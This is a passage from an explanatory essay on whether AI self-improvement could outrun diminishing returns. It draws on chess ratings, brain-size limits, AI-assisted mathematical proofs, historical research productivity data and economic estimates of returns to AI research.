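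The chess figures probably overstate hardware's contribution. Programmers were improving the software during the same decades, and comparing ratings with computing power alone can't separate the two effects. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a finding that a modern chess program could have matched Garry Kasparov on a single 1994 personal computer, while IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do so a few years later. Better software can therefore replace a great deal of hardware, which matters for any intelligence explosion that has to run on a fixed stock of chips.

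### Linear or exponential?

Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results:

Odds = 10^(rating difference ÷ 400)

The odds are the stronger player's expected score divided by the weaker player's, with a draw counting as half a point for each. A rating lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and Stockfish's lead over Carlsen means odds of about 46 to one.

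A gain of 242 points multiplies the odds by four. Ten times the computing power therefore gives four times the odds, and twice the computing power gives about one and a half times the odds. Chess programs gained 37.6 points a year on average, which is linear growth in ratings but exponential growth in odds, at 24 per cent a year. (Go ratings don't convert so neatly, because Thompson and colleagues worked many of them out from ranks and handicaps.)

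Thorstad argues, partly from these data, that intelligence lags behind hardware, and he invites anyone who disagrees to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. The odds of winning at chess have grown exponentially, although it's debatable whether they measure intelligence any better than ratings do. A weaker form of his argument still holds, because computing power in chess grew faster than the odds, at 38 per cent a year. Returns therefore diminish even when measured in odds, but much less steeply than "linear gains" suggests.

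Some of the other measures could never have grown exponentially for long. Neither a drilling success rate nor a score for matching the shape of a protein can exceed 100 per cent. The average error in three-day forecasts was 3 degrees in 2017. If every tenfold increase in computing power kept removing a third of a degree, another billionfold increase would bring the error to zero, which is impossible because the atmosphere is chaotic. The straight-line trends seen so far in these measures must therefore flatten eventually.

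### Perfect play

In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues solved checkers, proving that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Even a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a program that has the solution. More intelligence could help only against weaker opponents, by tricking them into errors.

Most experts believe chess, which is too large to solve in this way, is also a draw. If so, ratings have a ceiling. Suppose a program can draw one game in ten against any opponent, even a perfect one, and loses the other nine. The perfect player scores 9.5 points for every half point the program gets, which is odds of 19 to one. No opponent, however much computing power it has, can therefore be rated more than about 510 points above that program.

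Games have such ceilings because the rules allow only a short list of moves. A checkers master can't improve their position by inventing a new piece, but engineers often do something similar. Many real jobs also have a maximum score, such as reading X-rays or transcribing speech. But people who get close to the maximum on one job can move on to another, and solving one research problem often reveals several more.

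AI research has limits in some areas but no obvious limit in others. No model can predict text perfectly, because writers are partly unpredictable, so prediction accuracy has a limit, much as skill at checkers does. But there is no obvious limit to the number of other abilities researchers could try to give a model.

### Why brains aren't bigger

Biologists have found reasons why brains would stop growing even if extra intelligence were still useful. If brains had stopped growing because it wasn't useful, that would be a bad sign for machines. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel calculated in 2012 that an ape living on raw food couldn't spend enough hours a day eating to support both a large body and as many neurons as a human has. They suggested that our ancestors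 got around this limit by cooking.

Wiring also takes up a larger share of larger brains. Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski showed in 2000 that across mammals, when the volume of connected brain tissue doubles, the volume of the long-distance wiring between its parts grows about 2.3-fold. Signals in a larger brain have further to travel too, and even the fastest nerve fibers carry them at only about 100 meters a second. Faster fibers have to be thicker, which makes the brain larger still. Fibers can't get much thinner than the thinnest existing ones, because random activity in their membranes would set off false signals.

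The energy limit mostly doesn't apply to machines. A data center that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Signals travel about two million times faster in optical fiber than in the fastest nerves, so a signal could cross a machine 200 kilometers wide in a millisecond, about the time a signal in a fast nerve fiber takes to travel ten centimeters.

Computers have the wiring problem too. Chips that work together on one model spend much of their time and energy exchanging data. Size also limits speed. A machine that thought a million times faster than a brain would have to fit within 20 centimeters to keep the same delays relative to its thinking. A very large mind can therefore be very fast only if its parts work mostly on their own.

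These findings suggest that food and anatomy helped determine the size of the human brain, so the human level is unlikely to be a natural maximum for intelligence. They don't show how much more a larger brain could do.

### Chimpanzees and culture

A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet people have built nuclear reactors while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. If the difference in brains explains the difference in achievement, a somewhat better brain can bring enormous returns.

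Culture explains much of it, though. People with brains about as large as ours have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and for more than nine-tenths of that time none of them farmed, wrote or smelted metal. Their descendants learned to do those things without larger brains, because each generation started with what earlier ones had learned. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on questions about space, quantity and cause and effect, but were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else.

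Culture isn't enough without the right brain, since chimpanzees raised in human homes have never learned to hold a conversation. Most likely, a fairly small change in the brain allowed knowledge to build up over generations, and that knowledge produced most of the remaining difference in ability between chimpanzees and humans. In that case, the leap from chimpanzees to humans is a poor guide to what a further threefold improvement would bring. AI systems already learn from human culture, so gaining access to it can't give them the same leap. They might make an equivalent leap if many copies could pool everything they learned, which people can do only slowly, by talking and writing.

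### People at the top of ability tests

Differences among people are smaller but easier to study. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in the 1970s, has followed people who scored in roughly the top 1 per cent on mathematics tests at about age 13. The top quarter of this group later earned more doctorates and patents, and published more scientific papers, than the bottom quarter. Differences in creative output remained among people with the same level of degree. This is good evidence against the idea that ability stops mattering once a person is clever enough.

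The study doesn't show that ability is all that matters. Even in the top quarter, most people never got a patent, and a high score at 13 partly reflects good teaching and encouragement. For an earlier study of gifted children in California, the psychologist Lewis Terman tested William Shockley and Luis Alvarez and turned them away. Both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, which none of the children he accepted won.

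These studies also can't test Chalmers's proportionality thesis, because ability tests only rank people. A score of 160 is much rarer than a score of 130, but no one knows how much more intelligence it represents.

In 1957 William Shockley suggested that a few scientists publish far more than the rest because writing a paper takes about eight different abilities, such as finding a good problem, recognizing a result and knowing when to stop, and a scientist's output depends on all of them multiplied together. Someone 50 per cent better at each of the eight would produce about 26 times as much. If that is roughly right, small improvements in all eight abilities could make AI systems vastly more productive as researchers, but a 50 per cent improvement in only one would raise their output by just 50 per cent.

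### The Riemann hypothesis

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and in October it released hundreds of results at once.

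The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It says that the zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero, all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that in August Anthropic's model Claude couldn't prove the hypothesis but made significant progress on a related problem. By October AI had proved a weaker version, which says only that the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the full hypothesis.

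The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem was the real Riemann hypothesis. Several independently written programs then checked the reasoning. One of them checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

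The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence so far that human mathematicians were not close to the limit of what is possible. Generations of them had tried to prove it. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof would almost certainly need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields, and he later guessed that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's timeline, which begins with an OpenAI result on October 6 and ends with the finished proof on November 16, less than six weeks later.

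It is harder to tell what Claude had that people lacked. Alpöge chose the problem, found a simpler setting in which two ideas worked together, and led Claude to the right version of that setting for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument uses more areas of mathematics than Alpöge had mastered. An assistant with expert knowledge of every field, working very fast, might have managed this without being more intelligent than a good mathematician. So the proof shows that it was possible to do better than the whole profession had, but some of the improvement may come from speed and breadth of knowledge rather than greater intelligence.

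The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has also been working on a proof, without AI. His draft runs to more than 900 pages, and he says it has many problems and is far from ready. If he can repair it, people were much closer to a proof than the long wait made it seem.

Hutter's test for superhuman intelligence was whether people could follow a slow-motion recording of it. Human experts have already worked through the October proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The November proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to it, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written with the help of three AI systems, still relies on 13 statements that it doesn't prove. But within five days of the original release, the Lean proof had been shortened to 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of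 its original length, so much of the difficulty may come from how the proof was written. Nothing so far suggests that people will never understand it. Understanding it wouldn't show that they could have found it, though, because following a proof is much easier than finding one.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight, and that the AI proofs haven't done so. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it has little bearing on whether AI can find valid arguments that people missed. The lack of human insight might even make an intelligence explosion more worrying, because AI systems could keep building on results that no person understood well enough to question.

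### Elliptic curves

Progress has been slower on another problem in number theory. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its infinitely many solutions in fractions. If there are only finitely many solutions, the rank is zero. High ranks are rare. One standard catalog contains hundreds of thousands of curves of rank 2 but only 19 of rank 5.

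Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun did not reach 29 until 2024. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ava Howell reached 30 and then 31 within days. Bischoff reported in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that they used a relatively simple prompt and an unreleased version of Claude.

After that the record rose by only one. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* reported in November that searchers had gone through roughly 10 billion billion curves and found thousands with rank at least 30 or 31, but just three with rank at least 32. All the new records use a technique that Elkies invented in 2006. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the three, had half expected someone with an unpublished method to set a new record every week, but he sees no hint that anyone has such a method.

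This looks like the chess data, because each additional step took vastly more searching. But two steps in a few days and a third within three months is still much faster than one step in 18 years. The record may also be close to a mathematical maximum, which no searcher could pass, however intelligent. Nobody knows whether ranks have a maximum, but one well-known probabilistic argument predicts that only finitely many curves have a rank above 21.

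The comparison does show that AI success in mathematics is uneven. Alpöge and Claude found a new way to combine existing ideas in their work on the Riemann hypothesis. AI has also made an old idea about ranks far more productive, but settling whether ranks are limited seems to require a new idea.

### What checkable problems leave out

The Riemann hypothesis is less open than other famous problems to the objection that AI companies announce whichever ones happen to be easy for AI. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that people had named it for decades as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI.

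Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence behind the proof doesn't extend much beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. AI systems might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics is unusually favorable to AI because a computer can reject every wrong answer and the system can try again repeatedly. A wedding happens once, and the guests may disagree about whether it went well. Success on checkable problems is therefore strong evidence that AI can find what experts have missed when a reliable test exists, but it is weak evidence about AI's judgment without such a test.

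AI research falls in between. A program can measure whether new code runs faster or whether a small model predicts text better. If Yudkowsky is right, AI systems should become very good at that kind of work. Other questions are harder to test, such as which line of research will still matter in two years, or whether a method that works on small models will work on large ones. Checking the Riemann proof took half an hour on a computer, but a full test of a new way to train large models can take months and a sizable share of a company's chips.

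## The historical record of research getting harder

Human research has a much longer record than AI research, and in most fields that economists have measured, it has taken more and more people to keep progress going at the same pace. The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who compared progress with research effort in computer chips, farming, medicine and hundreds of companies. They use a simple ratio:

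Research productivity = percentage growth in output ÷ effective number of researchers

Output might be the number of transistors on a chip or the amount of corn an acre produces. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the pay of a highly educated worker, so less talented, lower-paid researchers count for less. Research productivity is constant if a fixed team can keep output growing by the same percentage every year. This is a demanding standard, because the same percentage means a larger absolute improvement each year. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

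### Chips, crops, medicine and companies

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, which is 35 per cent a year with continuous compounding. Over the same period, research effort rose 18-fold, or 6.8 per cent a year. Since the growth rate of transistor counts stayed the same, research productivity fell to one-eighteenth of its 1971 level.

Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew by about 1.5 per cent a year and roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better corn seed increased 23-fold between 1969 and 2009. In medicine, the number of new drugs approved each year in the United States showed little trend from 1970 to 2015, although drug companies' research effort grew ninefold. For every published clinical trial on cancer, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. This figure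 had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research in a field can get easier before it gets harder.

Research productivity fell at more than 85 per cent of the publicly traded American companies in the sample. These data are weaker, because sales and share prices change for many reasons besides new ideas.

The table compares growth in output with growth in effort. The crop rows all use the average yield growth of the four crops.

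| Field | Output growth per year | Effort growth per year | Output growth ÷ effort growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 35% | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1.5% | 7.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1.5% | 4.2% | 0.4 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 1.5% | 1.7% | 0.9 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.2 |
| Whole US economy since the 1930s | 1.5% | 4.3% | 0.3 |

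When both rates are steady, the last column is r, the returns to research. Chip density doubled more than 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. Medicine isn't in the table because life expectancy rises by a roughly constant number of years per decade, not by a constant percentage.

### Why harder ideas don't settle the question

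Thorstad, who uses the chip figures as his main example of ideas getting harder to find, argues that even a slow decline in research productivity would become very large over many cycles of self-improvement. That is true, but growth in the research workforce compounds too, and research productivity alone doesn't show which compounds faster.

Suppose chip density had grown by only 1 per cent a year, with the same 18-fold increase in effort. Research productivity would still have fallen 18-fold, because when growth is steady, productivity falls by the same factor as effort rises. But r would have been 0.15 instead of 5.1. So we can't infer from rising effort alone that self-improvement would fizzle out.

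Bloom and colleagues estimate that β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find in Jones's equation, is only 0.2 for chips. At that rate, and with no duplication of work, each doubling of chip density would take a fixed team about 15 per cent longer than the last. If every doubling of density also doubled the number of chip researchers, with β unchanged, each doubling would instead take 43 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling took two years, density would then reach infinity in less than five years.

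In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish two feedback loops. In the first, existing technology affects the next discovery, and in the second, better technology affects research by making AI more capable. Historical data on ideas getting harder to find measure only the first loop.

An r above 1 implies an explosion only if doubling the output also doubles the research workforce. That isn't true of chips, because a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much research, and it isn't true of corn today. For most of history, though, better harvests did lead to more people, and therefore to more inventors. The true r for chips may have been lower than 5.1, because chipmakers benefited from discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, that aren't included in the count of chip research.

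### When more people meant more inventors

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) compares a model of population growth with estimates of world population going back a million years. In the model, technology determines how many people the land can feed, and each person has the same small chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. A larger population therefore improves technology faster, which makes the population grow faster still. The model predicts that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, and until recently it roughly was.

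| Year | World population (millions) | Growth per year in the following period |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1650 | 545 | 0.23% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Between 10,000 BC and 1960, population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold. In the standard model of self-improvement, this is close to a growth exponent of 2, which leads to a mathematical singularity. The 1960 model that predicted an infinite population in 2026 relied on the same pattern. (Its exact date was Friday, November 13.)

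This acceleration doesn't require ideas to stay equally easy to find. Kremer shows that if each invention added only a fixed amount to technology, so that its percentage effect kept shrinking, population growth would still have risen with roughly the two-thirds power of population. This is because population responded so strongly to technology. If land accounts for a third of output, as he assumes, doubling technology eventually lets eight times as many people live at the same standard. Growth then accelerates whenever r is above one third, which is roughly the first table's value for the modern American economy.

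Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice age ended around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania, where people had lost the ability to make bone tools. The inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. This order had a 1 in 120 chance of arising at random. But this is a sample of only five regions, which also differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

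The early population figures are rough too, and growth stopped for long periods, such as during the Mongol invasions and the Black Death. Still, growth sped up too much over thousands of years for measurement error to explain. This acceleration is the best historical example of a feedback loop in which better technology produced more researchers and faster progress.

The feedback weakened because better technology no longer produced more inventors, not because people ran out of inventions. Technology eventually improved faster than population could grow, so incomes rose, and richer people had fewer children. Population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s.

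AI could restore that connection, since a company that makes its AI systems cheaper to run can run more of them as researchers. Adding an AI researcher would also take far less time than raising and educating a person. But the company might use the savings to serve more customers instead, and the feedback would weaken much as it did when richer families chose to have fewer children.

### Who counts as a researcher?

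Estimates of r depend heavily on what counts as research effort. Bloom and colleagues measured the growth of research effort on chips in several ways. Counting only the share of each company's research that was about semiconductors, as estimated from its patents, gives an eightfold increase. A broad count gives a 26-fold increase, and Intel's spending alone gives a 347-fold increase. The corresponding values of r are about 7.3, 4.6 and 2.6, all well above 1.

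The record is less clear in other fields. Research productivity for cotton fell almost fourfold if only seed research counts, but rose if research on pests and weeds counts as well. For the economy as a whole, Kremer assumes in his calibration that technology improves by 2 per cent a year while population grows by 1 per cent, which implies an r of 2. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of 0.3, because research spending has grown much faster than population. Whether the historical r for the whole economy is above or below 1 therefore depends on whether everyone counts as a potential inventor or only people who do research for a living.

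Another objection is that progress comes from replacing old fields rather than improving them. Steam engines may have become hard to improve, but then people invented electric motors. If new fields made up for the exhaustion of old ones, research productivity would fall in each field but stay constant across the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues find that economy-wide research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s. Most of this fall again reflects a 23-fold rise in research effort, while growth slowed by less than half. New fields have therefore kept growth going, but only with far more researchers.

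Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all the additional researchers may have gone into improving existing products, and that the few who create new fields may be as productive as ever. They think this is unlikely, since it would be odd for a growing population to put no more people into the one kind of research that wasn't getting harder.

### More papers without more progress

The problem might also lie in how people organize research. In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "production-progress paradox". The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress was constant or slowing by the available measures. For example, the share of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries that were less than 20 years old fell from 90 per cent in 1970 to 50 per cent in 2015. Researchers who compared prize-winning discoveries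 from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, despite the enormous growth in funding.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that science is running out of easy discoveries, because better tools keep opening up new fields. They suggest that the sheer number of papers is part of what slows progress. Scientists can read only so much, so they concentrate on work that is already well known and overlook unusual ideas. Universities reward frequent publication, which discourages risky projects that might produce one important paper after many years. If that is right, using AI to write more papers would do little to speed up science, because a shortage of papers isn't what slows it.

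This gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that human institutions are to blame for slow progress, but institutions can't be the whole explanation. Chipmakers and seed companies earn money from better chips and seeds, not from citations, and their research productivity fell too. The measures of scientific progress are also imperfect. One based on citations classifies the protein-structure program AlphaFold as not disruptive.

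So far, AI seems to have increased scientific output without clearly increasing progress. A study by Hao and colleagues, described in Kapoor and Narayanan's *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), found that scientists who used AI published 67 per cent more papers than their peers, received three times as many citations and became team leaders four years earlier. But research that used AI moved towards problems with plenty of data, and the range of topics narrowed in the fields that adopted it.

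These are associations, as *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* points out, and the most ambitious scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI. The study dates from 2024, when AI was mostly a tool for human scientists, so it provides little evidence about AI systems that do most of the research themselves.

### Researchers that can be copied

Part of the historical slowdown comes from human limits that machines may not share. As knowledge accumulates, each person can master a smaller fraction of it. Inventors now receive their first patent at a later age and work in larger teams. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) suggests that AI could avoid this limit by combining knowledge from many fields. If so, research would be easier for AI than the historical record implies.

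But machines have long been far better than people at particular research tasks. Telescopes let people see further and computers do arithmetic faster, yet neither set off an explosion, because people still had to do everything else. In Jones's model, the immediate benefit of slightly better machines depends on their share of research spending. If machines account for 30 per cent of spending, making them 10 per cent better speeds up research by only about 3 per cent. As they improve without taking on new tasks, their share of spending shrinks, and so does the benefit of the next improvement. History is therefore a better guide to AI that assists human researchers than to AI that replaces them.

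Judging by the historical record, if AIs did all the research but their number and ability stayed fixed, they would probably find each further percentage gain harder, as people have. We can't tell from the record whether their number and ability would grow fast enough to make up for this. r ranges from 0.2 for corn seed to about 5 for chips, so there is no typical value to apply to AI software.

Even a reliable historical value might not hold once researchers can be copied. The workforces in these studies mostly grew by less than 10 per cent a year, while an AI company might expand its research workforce a thousandfold in a short time. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the number of researchers who can work usefully in parallel at any time is limited. No number of today's engineers could double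 a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try out some changes before they can design the next ones. Better tools for dividing and coordinating work raise this limit, but someone has to develop them first.

In Trammell's model, a historical r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed resources, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. If the limit on parallel work rises more slowly than the number of AI researchers, the explosion may be slower, or growth may settle at a higher but steady rate. Trammell suggests testing this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The results would show at what point additional agents mostly repeat one another's work.

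## Estimates of whether AI research could outrun diminishing returns

No other industry can stand in for AI software, so several groups have estimated its returns to research, r, directly. Most of their central estimates lie between 0.8 and 2, some below and some above 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

### Efficiency gains and researcher numbers

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) starts from the point when AI systems can do all AI research without human help. It argues that companies could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and that progress would therefore already be much faster than it is now. Whether progress then sped up further would depend on r.

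Eth and Davidson estimated r by dividing the rate of software improvement in several areas of machine learning and computer science by the growth in the number of human researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their estimates as ranging from 1 to 4. Eth and Davidson concluded that feedback from AI would probably overcome diminishing returns.

The weakest part of this method is that it uses the number of people to measure all research effort. If efficiency doubles every nine months, r is 1.07 when effort is measured by staff at the leading AI companies, whose number doubles in just under ten months. It is 4.4 when effort is measured by research and engineering staff across the whole industry, whose number grows by only 23 per cent a year. Including the compute that researchers use for experiments lowers r to 0.8, because spending on compute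 has been growing 3.7-fold a year.

In *Estimating idea production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho compared statistical methods for such estimates. They estimated r at 0.83 for computer chess, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12. Chess programs have a long and precise record of improvement, but progress on a single game may run out sooner than progress on AI in general. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used data on computer vision and estimated r at 1.2, with a much wider range of 0.4 to 3.6.

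Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is the only one of these entirely above the threshold, and language models are also the most relevant case. But they didn't treat the matter as settled, and titled their article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

All these figures come from years when companies were also buying many more chips. An explosion driven by software alone would have to happen without that growth in hardware.

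### Can researchers replace compute?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of its products. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might therefore spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels, so extra researchers with no extra compute would achieve nothing. Above 1, adding researchers can keep raising output even if compute never grows.

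Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, based on how the mix of the two changed with their relative prices. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make compute easy to replace with researchers. When they instead counted how many experiments on the scale of the largest current models the compute could support, the elasticity was −0.10 (standard error 0.18), which is indistinguishable from zero.

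The two results differ so much because the largest models kept growing. Suppose a company's compute increases a hundredfold, but its largest model also takes a hundred times as much compute to train. Each researcher has far more total compute to work with, so by that measure the company seems to have substituted chips for people as chips became cheaper. But the company can still run only the same number of frontier experiments, so if we count those instead, it seems to have kept researchers and experiments in a fixed proportion.

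The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need to know about large models from small experiments. If they can, a fixed stock of chips is a mild constraint, but if they have to test each idea at full size, that constraint could stop a software explosion. Ten years of data from four companies isn't enough to show which is true, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

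Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments that reach a given level of performance. This is a good reply if the experiments stay the same size. If researchers use the freed compute to run larger ones, the number of experiments doesn't rise, and the reply fails for the same reason as the optimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate.

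They give a similar answer to the objection that training each new model takes months. Companies can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training, though this leaves less of the gain for improving the model. For example, after a fourfold gain, a company could cut a four-month training run to two months and still get twice the effective compute. A large acceleration would not need the time per round to shrink towards zero, although a mathematical singularity would, as Forethought points out.

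### Tasks that only people can do

Eth and Davidson assume that AI does all the research. Until it does, the tasks left to humans can limit the pace of research, which is Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applied to research staff. If AI instantly does nine out of ten equally long kinds of task, researchers can spend all their time on the tenth and get through ten times as much research, but making the AI faster would not raise that any further.

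This assumes that research needs all ten tasks in fixed proportions. In practice, people can sometimes economize on the scarce one. A team with unlimited AI labor might run a hundred mediocre experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Tadepalli's model gives a formula for the most that research could speed up if AI labor were unlimited:

Maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of tasks only humans can do)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

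Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table compares fixed proportions with Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0 | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 | 5.9 |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 366 |
| 99 per cent | 100 | 134,000 |

If σ is 0.61, automating 90% of the tasks could thus speed up research several hundredfold, given enough AI labor. With a thousand times as much AI labor as human labor, the formula for limited labor gives a factor of 207. But nobody has measured σ for AI research. The value of 0.61 comes from a model of automation in the whole economy, based on evidence of how easily businesses can replace workers with machines.

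Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti studied the same effect for the whole economy in *Past automation and future A.I.: How weak links tame the growth explosion* (2026). In their model, automation speeds up economic growth only slowly, because output depends on the tasks that people still do, even when machines do most of the others extremely well. The remaining human tasks would limit AI research too, but they may disappear sooner than in the wider economy, because nearly all AI research is done on computers, while the economy also includes work such as nursing, plumbing and construction.

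Progress can also stall because AI is good at improving only some parts of a system. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that uses half of a chip's capacity, so no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast. If AI improved only parts with limits like this, there would be a "growth spurt" rather than a lasting acceleration.

### Two conditions for an explosion

In the usual models, enough poor researchers can replace any good one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, finds this implausible, since it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress:

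- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- **Efficiency** is how much research work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks.

A software explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. If only efficiency improves, AI labor becomes abundant, but the tasks that still need humans limit progress. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less AI labor. Greater efficiency has the same effect as adding AI researchers. Without it, their number is fixed, so progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

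Each condition is a ratio that has to exceed 1:

Efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

Capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Efficiency returns are r applied to the compute needed to run AI rather than to train it. Capability returns measure how many times the maximum speed-up in the table doubles when research effort doubles.

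Tadepalli uses the number of staff at leading AI companies as a measure of research effort. This number has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to a weighted average of four earlier estimates. Efficiency returns are therefore 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes with a 50 per cent success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Some of that growth came from increases in training compute, which would not be available in a software explosion, so Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of it to software. Software alone would have doubled the horizon about every 285 days.

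The next step converts a longer horizon into a larger share of research done by AI. METR has timed skilled people on 96 of its test tasks. Among the long tasks, each doubling of a length cutoff reduces the working hours in tasks above it by about 60 per cent. So if AI can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it, each doubling of the horizon automates 60 per cent of the remaining human work. If people still did half of all research, one doubling would leave them with 20 per cent and another with 8 per cent. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

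Both central estimates are above 1, but both intervals include values below it. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges:

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49 per cent |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37 per cent |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7 per cent |
| Neither condition holds | 7 per cent |

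Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the input ranges chosen for the simulation, and those ranges describe past AI development. A more robust result is that efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 per cent. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

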